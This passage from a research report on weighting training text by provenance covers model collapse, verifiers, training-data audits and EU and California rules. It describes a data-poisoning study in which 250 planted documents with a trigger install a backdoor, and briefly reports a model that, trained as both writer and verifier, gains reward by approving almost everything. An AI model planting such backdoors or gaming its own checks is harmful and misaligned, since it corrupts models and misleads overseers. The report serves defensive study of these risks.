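so the hint should change nothing, and a hint from a source that is never right should count against its answer. Both models that the researchers tested this way moved towards the hint in both cases. They did move away from an option when the hint said that it was not the answer. They seem to handle a statement about the answer better than a statement about the source.

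*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes *Learn2Discern*, a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to use a correct judgment. Slocum's models had the second problem, which a more accurate provenance record wouldn't fix. They could identify the documents as false but learned the claims anyway.

These prompt experiments test how models read sources, not what they would learn from the same sources in training. A prompt shows the model both versions together, but *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models often don't see several documents on one subject together during training. It adds that pretraining text usually comes without source information, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Training with source labels might therefore also improve how models read sources in a prompt, but that is a prediction.

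### Why a lower weight may not stop an attack

Repetition matters in training too, and an attacker may need surprisingly little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

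Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were too few, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

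This is awkward for provenance weighting, because a low weight shrinks the attacker's share of influence, and the share matters little here. Suppose that a backdoor needs the equivalent of 250 documents at normal weight, and that halving a document's weight halves its effect. If the attacker's documents have weight $w$ and the average weight is $\bar w$, the attacker needs

$$n = 250 \times \frac{\bar w}{w}$$

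documents. The average matters because developers usually divide all the weights by it. With a weight of 1 for recorded text and 0.2 for unrecorded text, the attacker needs:

| Share of training text with records | Average weight | Unrecorded documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 251 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 750 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 1,150 |

While records are rare, giving unrecorded text a low weight provides almost no protection, because nearly all text gets that weight. Even when 90% of text has records, the attacker needs fewer than five times as many pages, which software can produce in minutes. An attacker who buys expired domains or edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot could alter many more. Excluding unrecorded text would stop this attack however many pages the attacker wrote, unless some had forged records, but it would also remove most human writing.

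How a developer applies the weight could also matter. When Souly and colleagues packed more planted documents into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of training steps on planted text. If so, sampling unrecorded text one fifth as often would remove most of those steps. Multiplying its loss by 0.2 would keep every step but weaken each one, so it might protect less than the table suggests. Souly and colleagues didn't test weights, so both the table and this comparison are extrapolations.

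Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than current commercial ones.

A backdoor also differs from an ordinary falsehood because its trigger is a string that appears nowhere else, so no clean document teaches the model a different response to it. A false claim about baking has to compete with real recipes, and Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant one. Where true and false text compete, the ratio of their weights may well determine which one the model repeats. Weighting is therefore more promising against common errors than against a planted trigger.

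Provenance records may be more useful against planted triggers as a way to count how many documents come from each publisher. If a developer accepts at most 50 documents from any publisher without a track record, an attacker with 250 pages on one website gets only 50 of them into training, half the number that failed to plant a trigger in these experiments. The attacker could respond by spreading the pages over five websites, so the limit works only if the developer can tell that the same publisher is behind all five.

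## Training on machine-written text, with and without outside checks

Training text can also harm a model without an attacker. Models that learn from earlier models' output can gradually lose quality and variety, which is called model collapse. This is a common argument for giving human writing more weight than *synthetic text*, or model-written text. The argument's strength depends on whether the developer keeps the original text and whether anyone checks the new text.

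### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Model collapse can happen without any language. For example, one can start with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, draw ten numbers from it, and use their estimated mean and variance to define the next curve, then repeat the process with each new curve.

The usual estimate of the variance is right on average, so it may seem that the variance should stay near 1. It doesn't, because the errors multiply. If one estimate is 20% too low and the next is 20% too high, the result is $0.8 \times 1.2 = 0.96$. With $M$ numbers per generation, the typical variance after $g$ generations is roughly $e^{-g/(M-1)}$:

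| Generations | 10 numbers each | 100 numbers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.36 |

The average variance over many runs stays at 1, but only because a few runs reach enormous variances while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others. The mean also drifts, and nothing corrects it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each model is trained on a sample of the previous model's output, with any fixed sample size, the variance eventually goes to zero and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Rare things tend to disappear first. A word that appears once in every 1,000 words of the original text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words, and if the next model learns only from that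 sample, the word can't come back.

They also tested a real language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m, and measured its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, fine-tuned only on the previous model's output, did 20 to 28 points worse. When every generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

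That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original text, because the models that kept some also trained for ten passes instead of five. Generating text by searching for likely continuations probably also removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have. The result made model collapse widely known, but it shows what happens when developers throw away most or all of the original text.

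### What changes when the original text stays

Developers usually add new text to what they already have, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old text with accumulating it. The researchers pretrained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each model was trained only on the previous model's stories, the loss on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next. The loss stayed level or fell when each model was trained on the original stories plus the output of every earlier model. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference.

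A version with linear regression gives exact figures. If $E_1$ is the error of a model trained on the original data, the expected error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le 1.65\,E_1.$$

When data accumulate across generations, the data added in generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. After 100 generations, the squared error is 1.63 times its original size if the data accumulate and 100 times if each generation's data replace the last.

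The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fixed body of text that was used repeatedly in training therefore protected the later models, even though no person had written it. The experiment is not evidence that human text is especially good at preventing collapse, though a developer who wants a model to reflect how people write still needs human text.

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports that accumulation alone can't make models better over the generations. In Gerstgrasser's experiments with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

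*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser, because an error can stop falling without growing forever. Researchers use "collapse" for both. But the theoretical result seems hard to reconcile with practice. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports pretraining experiments in which the best mixtures were about 12.5% synthetic for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. The larger model wasn't tested above 25%, so its best share could be higher.

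### How much more a real example should count

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculate the best weights for a developer who collects $n$ new real examples in every round, generates $m$ synthetic ones from the previous model, and no longer has the older real data. The real examples together get a weight of $w$, and the synthetic ones get $1-w$. Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, and measure error in units of the variance of one example. The expected squared error in round $t$ is then

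$$V_t = \frac{w^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\left(V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

The synthetic examples carry over the old model's error, $V_{t-1}$, and add sampling noise of their own. After many rounds $V_t$ settles, and with $k = n/m$ the weight that makes it smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}.$$

With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. It follows that each real example should count $1/w^*$ times as much as each synthetic one. In the table, an error of 1 is what the developer would get from the current round's real examples alone:

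| Real to synthetic examples | Best weight of a real example, if a synthetic one has 1 | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 1 to 10 | 3.70 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 1 to 100 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Weighting hardly matters when most of the data are real. If a quarter of the examples were synthetic, close to the estimated share of web pages containing machine-written text, a real example should count only about 1.26 times as much as a synthetic one. Giving synthetic examples 0.2 times the weight of real ones would be right only if there were 20 of them for every real one.

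When synthetic data dominate, however, the gain is large, and a developer who can't tell the two kinds apart has to use equal weights. He et al. conclude that real and synthetic data should stay distinguishable. This is about the best mathematical argument for recording origin. But "real" in their analysis means a fresh, unbiased sample of whatever the model should learn, which would include a thermometer reading but not a person's essay repeating a common myth. Synthetic data also help in this analysis only because the old model preserves some information from real data that the developer no longer has. A developer who kept all the real data would gain much less from them.

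No one can yet use such formulas to choose the right training mixture for a large language model. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a minimum rate of human data for distributions over separate items, such as tokens, and point out that an earlier bound can become meaningless when the number of items is very large.

### Selecting the good output

So far, nobody has looked at the synthetic data before training on them. A *verifier* is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects synthetic text first. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how good a verifier has to be when a model supplies yes-or-no answers and a share $p$ of them is wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones after selection if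 $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data and random errors, a simple classifier trained on the accepted answers becomes perfect if $p$ is below $p_\star$, and wrong about everything if $p$ is above it. With no verifier, $p_\star$ is one half. The ratio $\phi/\psi$ is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. For the 80/20 verifier it is 4, which gives a $p_\star$ of 0.8. Even if 79% of the answers are wrong, a small majority of those this verifier accepts are correct, which is enough with unlimited data. If the verifier keeps missing the same kind of mistake, more data won't help, because the errors no longer average out.

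Feng and colleagues tested the idea by having models predict the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that summarize what a matrix does). The generating model was right to within 1% on 20.2% of the problems. When it listed 50 candidate answers, the list contained a correct one 60.4% of the time, but the answer it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time, so it often produced a right answer but failed to rank it first. A new model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, although the generator's error rate was about 80%, so the formula is a rough guide when its assumptions don't hold.

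In a second test, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and researchers compared rules for selecting which ones to train on. The best rule kept the summaries most similar to those written by professionals. Training on the top eighth of Llama 2's summaries by this measure gave a better model than training on the full set of professional ones. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. Llama 2's selections from its own summaries worked better, perhaps because it favored examples that were easy to learn. A model's skill at writing is therefore a poor guide to its skill at checking, so a provenance record that lists an impressive model as the verifier is weak evidence that the text is good.

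Letting a model check itself is still risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models judging wrong answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own, even though they didn't know which model had written each answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model trained as both writer and verifier can earn more reward simply by approving more, until it approves almost everything. A record for synthetic text should therefore name both the model that wrote it and the one that checked it.

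### What a biased verifier does

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a model that repeatedly generates data and retrains on what a verifier accepts. They use linear regression, so the model is a list of numbers $\theta$ that should match a true list $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate of $\theta^\star$, called $\theta_c$, and accepts data consistent with it to within a margin. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$.

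In the first round, filtering removes many of the examples in which the model's random errors are large. This reduces the variance of the next model but also shifts it towards the verifier's bias. Retraining helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. This can happen when the original model had little real data to learn from, the verifier is fairly accurate and many synthetic examples pass.

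The pull continues in every later round. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to $\theta_c$ as the number of accepted examples grows from round to round. A stricter verifier only makes it converge faster.

Suppose the true average for lead in the kitchen tap is 20 micrograms per litre, the verifier's belief is 22, and each round moves the model's estimate a fifth of the way towards 22. Ignoring random noise, two models with different starting points would change as follows:

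| Round | Estimate of the first model | Its error | Estimate of the second model | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 21.2 | 1.2 | 21.7 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 21.9 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 2.0 |

After four rounds, the first model is almost exactly right, and a developer who stopped testing then would think the verifier was excellent. The second model starts out more accurate than its verifier, so it only gets worse.

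Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. With a strong verifier, the model reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.6. But the strong verifier had learned from those 60,000 digits, so the image model indirectly used information from them. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed. In a test with news summaries, a small language model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the same model without filtering made no real progress. The verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, so this test didn't measure how a biased verifier affects a language model.

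*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that filtering moves collapse elsewhere rather than removing it, because the model ends up imitating the verifier's mistakes instead of its own. One advantage is that outsiders can measure a verifier's error rate on difficult test cases.

### When stricter checking makes things worse

Even checking generated answers against the truth doesn't guarantee improvement. Sheen and Zhou's *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) analyzes a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within a distance $\delta$ of the truth. The model has an error left over from its original training, and it adds random noise of size $\tilde\sigma$ to each answer, much as a chatbot adds some randomness to its choice of words.

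If there is little noise, the answers that pass mostly belong to questions the model already handles well, so training on them teaches it very little. With more noise, a random error sometimes cancels the model's own error, and the accepted answer is better than the one it would normally give. Too much noise wastes most of the answers. Sheen and Zhou distinguish four cases, which work out like this when retraining updates the whole model:

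| Check and noise | Effect on the model's original error |
|---|---|
| Loose check: $\delta$ is larger than the original error | Shrinks if the noise is much larger than $\delta$ |
| Strict check, with noise larger than the original error | Shrinks by a factor of about $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$ |
| Strict check, with noise between $\delta$ and the original error | Shrinks by a similar factor, but the accepted examples are fewer and less varied, which can add new error |
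| Strict check, with noise smaller than $\delta$ | Hardly shrinks |

When retraining updates only part of the model, as developers often do to save computing, the error can fall and then rise as the check gets stricter. If retraining updates the whole model and the check is strict enough relative to the noise, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor. This analysis assumes that the verifier is unbiased, so it doesn't pull the model towards a wrong answer.

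They tested this on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A simple model generated ratings for 32,000 pairs, and the verifier accepted those close enough to the human rating. The retrained model did best when both the strictness of the check and the amount of noise were intermediate. When the researchers kept the number of accepted examples fixed, a strict check did best, which suggests that strict checks had done worse partly because they left too few examples to learn from. The results may not carry over to prose, because the answers in this test were single numbers.

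A provenance record should therefore state how strict a check was as well as whether the text passed.

### Armstrong's experiment

Also in October 2026, *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) directly tested whether knowing the source of synthetic text helps a developer choose what to train on. Joss Armstrong, who works at the telecommunications company Ericsson, ran the experiment in two parts, using text about financial risks.

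The first part tested whether software can identify a text's source from its wording. A classifier trained on text from seven language models named the right one 98.7% of the time. Armstrong then had another model rewrite the texts:

| Version of the text | Word-based classifier | Neural-network classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
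| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

On restyled text, the neural network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 14% of the time with seven models. A classifier that was allowed to decline to answer still named a single wrong source for 41% of the restyled passages. Training on examples of the same kinds of rewriting brought accuracy back above 99%, but a forger could use a kind that the developer hadn't anticipated.

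The classifier still distinguished human from machine text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. However, the human texts were paragraphs from company filings dated 2019 or earlier, while the machine texts were summaries. The classifier may have learned to distinguish filings from summaries, so the result might not hold for other text.

In the second part, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote 160 texts, a rule selected 80 of them, and the model trained on those 80. Armstrong repeated this for three generations, with four rules:

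- The source rule kept the texts that a source classifier found hardest to attribute to one source.
- The reference rule kept the texts that a separate, smaller language model found most predictable.
- The random rule made a new random selection each time.
- The fixed rule used the same random selection throughout.

Armstrong ran the source and reference rules five times each and the two controls three times each. After each generation, he measured the model's perplexity on 200 paragraphs written by people. It rose by 7.37 points per generation with the source rule, 7.54 with the reference rule and 7.39 with the random rule, so the models got worse at about the same rate with all three rules. The source and reference rules shared only about 36 of their 80 texts. After one generation, the reference rule was ahead in all five runs, but it later lost its lead.

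The difference between the two main rules was 0.18 points per generation, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 1.27 and a *p*-value of 0.746. This interval is too wide to show that the rules are equally good. Armstrong estimates that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 points per generation, a fifth of the total rate of decline. It would have missed most smaller effects.

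The experiment also differed from provenance weighting in several ways. Every candidate text was synthetic, so neither rule could favor human writing. The source rule relied on a classifier's prediction rather than a record, and the classifier had not been trained on text from the model whose output it was classifying. The reference rule measured how predictable a text was to another model, which is no evidence that the text is true. The result is a reason not to assume that a source signal is useful for selecting training text, but it doesn't count against either of the proposal's two bets, that human decisions signal value and that external confirmations signal truth.

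If a developer needs to know which model wrote a text, someone has to record the model's identity when the text is generated, because a simple rewrite can destroy the evidence.

### Human origin or outside information

Together, these studies suggest that models avoid collapse when each round of training includes information that the previous model lacked or would otherwise have lost. This information can come from human writing or from a verifier. The text's origin does not itself determine the outcome, since machine-written stories stabilized Gerstgrasser's models, and selected machine summaries trained a better model than the full set of human ones.

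Human work is still important in most of these experiments because it provides the standard for judging synthetic examples. People wrote the reference summaries, rated the sentence pairs and drew the digits that trained the verifier. A verifier lets a developer reuse that work on a huge number of synthetic examples, but if Yi and colleagues are right, the model will eventually learn the verifier's errors.

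An editor who approves a machine-written article makes a human decision and also acts as a verifier. If approval raised the article's training weight regardless of the editor's error rate, even approvals that add no information would raise it.

An experiment could compare the two bets by training the same model on four sets of text about the same subjects: human and machine text, each with and without external confirmation. If confirmed machine text worked as well as confirmed human text, origin would add nothing once someone had checked the content. Human text might still do better among the unconfirmed sets. The comparison should run for several generations, since a biased verifier can look good in the early ones.

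For now, the sensible weight depends on the subject. Where software can easily check an answer, as in formal mathematics and much of programming, there is a good case for weighting the check heavily and largely ignoring who wrote the answer. But *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) points out that a mathematical solution with two errors that cancel can pass a check of its final answer, and the model then learns the bad steps. A measure of how repetitive the model's output was doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 after five rounds of training on its own unchecked solutions. The measure rose to about 0.40 when software checked only the answers and to 0.35 when software checked the reasoning.

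Tests of programs can also reject valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines tests that AI agents write and recommends trying each test on several valid solutions, since a test that accepts one may wrongly reject another.

News and medical text is much more expensive to check, so a developer who trained only on confirmed text would lose most of it. For fiction and personal letters, human origin may be the only evidence in the record that a text contains something a model couldn't have produced from its existing training data. Extra weight for human writing is therefore easiest to defend in these genres.

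## Who would keep the records and check their use

Giving extra weight to human writing, or to text that has passed a check, only makes sense if somebody can vouch for the writer or the checker. That requires six jobs: issuing identities, signing records, holding registries, correcting and revoking records, auditing the issuers, and checking that developers apply the weights they announce. Existing organizations do parts of the first five, mostly for other purposes. Work on the sixth is still almost entirely confined to research papers.

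### Identities and signatures

On the web, companies known as *certificate authorities* check who an applicant is and then sign a certificate that ties a public key to the applicant's name. A browser accepts the certificate if it leads back to an authority on the browser's list.

C2PA uses the same arrangement. Its list of authorities was internal and unofficial until it set up a conformance programme, according to C2PA (2025). The certificate authority SSL.com announced in September 2025 that it had joined the new list (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025). C2PA froze the earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026, but content signed under it stays valid under the older rules, so a developer has to decide whether to accept content signed under either list.

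These certificates go to products such as cameras and publishing systems. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that each certificate contains an assurance level, which reflects how secure the product is. If the newspaper's publishing system has a high level, the software probably protects its key well, but this isn't evidence that the editors are careful. A scheme that gave more weight to text from products with higher levels would mainly favor publishers with expensive software.

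The Creator Assertions Working Group's identity assertions fill part of the gap for people and organizations. Researchers can also get a permanent ID number from ORCID, a nonprofit. Anyone can register for one, so the number is weak evidence of identity until a university or publisher confirms who holds it.

Publishers, laboratories and public bodies would do the signing. In October 2026, the British government announced a trial of signing some of its own content in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Signatures could make it harder to impersonate a ministry.

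### Registries, corrections and stolen keys

Web archives are the nearest thing to a registry for ordinary pages. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies, but a developer has to trust the archive's date, and a copy doesn't show who wrote the page or whether anyone checked it.

Scholarly publishing has a much better system. Crossref, a nonprofit whose members are mostly publishers, registers a permanent identifier for each article, and the publisher can later mark the article as corrected or retracted. In 2023 Crossref also acquired the Retraction Watch database, a large collection of retractions and their reasons, and made it free to use. A developer could look up every paper shortly before training and lower the weight of the retracted ones. The reduction could depend on the reason, since a journal may retract a paper because its data were invented or because the journal printed it twice.

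A permanent identifier gives every copy of an article one place where anyone can look for later corrections, which a signed manifest does not. News has no widely used identifier of this kind. Even if it did, a developer would have to find the identifier for a copy that may no longer include it, and a correction issued after training would come too late for that model.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a trusted time-stamp lets software confirm that a signature dates from when its certificate was valid, even if the authority has since revoked the certificate. This keeps honest old records usable. But suppose a thief steals a newspaper's key on 1 June and the newspaper notices on 10 June. A forged article time-stamped 5 June would appear valid because it predates the revocation. The authority would need to record when the theft happened, and developers would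 need to check each time-stamp against that date.

### Who audits the issuers

C2PA's conformance programme evaluates products and authorities and publishes a list of those that pass. According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), participants at launch only had to assert that they met the requirements, because full audits were complicated and the organizers wanted to start quickly. Such assertions are weak support for a system in which a certificate gives text more influence over a model, though they may be acceptable for labelling photographs.

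In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that certified websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Browsers also stopped trusting the certificates of its honest customers, including Dutch government websites. If a developer dropped a provenance issuer in the same way, text from every careful newspaper with a certificate from that issuer would immediately get less weight in training. Major browser makers now expect authorities to enter certificates in public append-only logs, so that a company can spot a false one in its name. Provenance issuers could log their certificates in the same way.

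None of this tests whether the confirmations are right. A better model for that is laboratory accreditation, in which national bodies inspect testing laboratories against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. A developer would learn more about the lead reading from Laboratory B's accreditation than from any C2PA certificate. Fact-checkers, peer reviewers and newspaper editors have no accreditation as strict.

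If a publisher falsifies 5% of its records, rechecking 100 at random will almost always uncover at least one false record. Suppose there are 10,000 publishers, each check takes half an hour, and auditors are paid $50 an hour. Auditing each publisher would take 50 hours, so auditing all of them would take 500,000 hours and cost $25 million. A large developer could afford this but a university lab couldn't, so it would make sense for developers to share one set of audits, though one auditor's mistakes would then affect every model.

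### Checking what went into a training run

A developer could announce weights for its training text and then ignore them. Dataset documentation doesn't prevent this. Datasheets for Datasets and Croissant, a machine-readable format from the industry group MLCommons, help developers describe a dataset, but readers have to take the description on trust.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check such statements in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023). Before training, the developer hashes each document $d_1, \dots, d_a$ and combines the hashes into a seed:

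$$s = h\big(h(d_1)\,\|\,h(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,h(d_a)\,\|\,r\big).$$

Here $h$ is the hash function, $\|$ means joining strings, and $r$ is a random number the developer chooses. The seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document produces an entirely different order, so the developer can't train on one dataset and later invent a more respectable one that would have led to the same model.

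During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. An auditor later receives the data, the code and the checkpoints. The most direct test is to rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computation. If the developer falsified 5 of 100 such segments, an auditor who reran ten at random would use a tenth of the original computation and have only a 42% chance of finding a falsified one.

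Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test, based on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. For document $d$ and the parameters $\theta_i$ at checkpoint $i$, they measure

$$M(d, \theta_i) = \bar\ell_{\text{unseen}}(\theta_i) - \ell_d(\theta_i),$$

the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the document. On average, $M$ peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document and then fades. If the developer skipped many documents or made up a checkpoint, the expected peak is weaker or missing. Testing 1% of the documents in every segment costs about 1.3% of the original computing, plus the cost of rerunning any segments that look suspicious.

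The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion tokens. The test could detect when a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of a segment. Secret additions are harder to find because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents to test for. They show up only if they change the parameters by an unusual amount, as they did when the team added web text that lengthened a segment by 50%, or computer code that lengthened it by 5%. Smaller additions can escape detection, and this gap is serious because 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data don't exist in advance.

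Nobody seems to have tried the method on provenance weights. How well it would work depends on how the developer applies them:

| Use of the record | What the auditor would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding text | That the run contained none of the excluded text | Small secret additions escape the tests |
| Sampling text more or less often | How often each text appears in the fixed order | The auditor must recompute the weights from the records |
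| Multiplying the loss | The multipliers in the training code | The same texts in the same order could have had other multipliers, so the auditor must rerun segments |
| Adding labels | The labelled text, which the seed covers | The auditor must check that each label matches its record |

Sampling looks like the best choice for a developer who wants outsiders to be able to check the weights. Choi and colleagues note that the fixed order can include repeated documents, so the published formula could determine how many times each document appears.

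### Models that name their sources

A newer approach trains the model itself to output the source of what it learned. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five fine-tuning datasets its own tag. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the dataset's tag to an answer only when a special marker preceded the question. On new questions, the tags were right about 96% of the time on average. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier did slightly better, at about 98%.

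That comparison makes it hard to know what the tags mean. The datasets cover subjects such as invented authors, medical questions and hazardous knowledge, so a model can often identify the right dataset from the topic. A tag can be correct even if the model learned the answer somewhere else. Mo and colleagues found that the tags still worked when they reduced the answers to a single letter, while methods that match the wording of answers failed. But their model could still use the question to identify the dataset.

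In a harder test, each question needed facts from two sources. The models named both in more than 99% of cases, but the researchers counted a success if both tags appeared anywhere in ten attempts, and they didn't penalize extra wrong tags. For the water report, a useful system would have to tell apart two newspapers that published the same reading for lead when only one had it confirmed, and the study didn't test this.

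DebugLM can also make a model refuse questions linked to a chosen dataset, and it did so almost perfectly without refusing other questions. If papers were retracted after training, a developer could use this to block them all at once, provided they belonged to one tagged source. In practice they would be scattered among millions of sound papers, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method works with millions of sources.

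The tags are also more useful to the developer than to an outsider. The developer has to build them in during training, and a dishonest developer could train a model to name a respectable source for everything. An auditor would still need something like proof of training data to check whether the tags were accurate.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The July 2026 changes to the Act did not change either date, according to ComplianceHub. In the official template, providers list the main datasets and, for scraped text, the web domains that supplied the most.

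California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including who owns or supplied the data, when it was collected, and whether the developer bought or licensed it or used synthetic data.

Neither law requires developers to publish how much weight each text had. A reader of the summaries may learn that a developer used Wikipedia and a forum, but not that Wikipedia counted ten times as much. Asking for the average weight of each major source would be a small addition and would give auditors a specific claim to test.

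Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers of new systems to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, which has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL. The law firm Cobalt notes that text already in circulation before August needs no mark, so nearly all the machine-written pages in existing web crawls are exempt.

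The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The code suggests using signed metadata together with watermarks, according to the picture agencies' association CEPIC. A text watermark is a slight statistical pattern in word choice, and rewriting can weaken it. Providers can also log what their models produce, so that people can later check whether a text came from a particular model. A log would suit provenance weighting well because the evidence is stored separately from the text. But a log of everything people generate with a chatbot would be extremely sensitive unless it held only hashes, and then changing one word of a text would make the lookup fail.

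According to IPTC, providers who sign the code also agree to keep any recognizable metadata on material their systems transform, as far as technically feasible. The model that tidied the reporter's draft should therefore have passed on the draft's record.

The exemptions matter to anyone who hopes to use the marks as a filter. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines exempt source code, translations, short outputs such as captions, and standard editing that doesn't change the meaning. Exempting code does little harm, since tests are better evidence of its quality than its origin is. Exempting translations is more of a problem, because someone could machine-translate a million pages into a small language without having to mark them, and detectors are weakest in those languages. The Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only after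 formal adoption in all the EU's languages (European Commission, 2026).

Marks would identify machine text only from providers who obey the law, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote something. The Act does give publishers one reason to record human decisions. They must visibly label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A signed record of the editor's approval would help a newspaper show that it qualifies for this exception.

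### Whether anyone would pay for attestations

These laws create some demand for records, but much less than a weighting scheme would need. Supporters of a broader market in attestations want to link signed statements along the whole AI supply chain. For a medical chatbot, there would be four types:

- *Training contribution:* a doctor attests that they wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training.
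- *Evaluation record:* a testing organization attests that a doctor reviewed 100 of the model's answers.
- *Output provenance:* the developer attests that a particular answer came from a particular version of the model.
- *Downstream use:* the maker of a health app attests that they used this model to build it.

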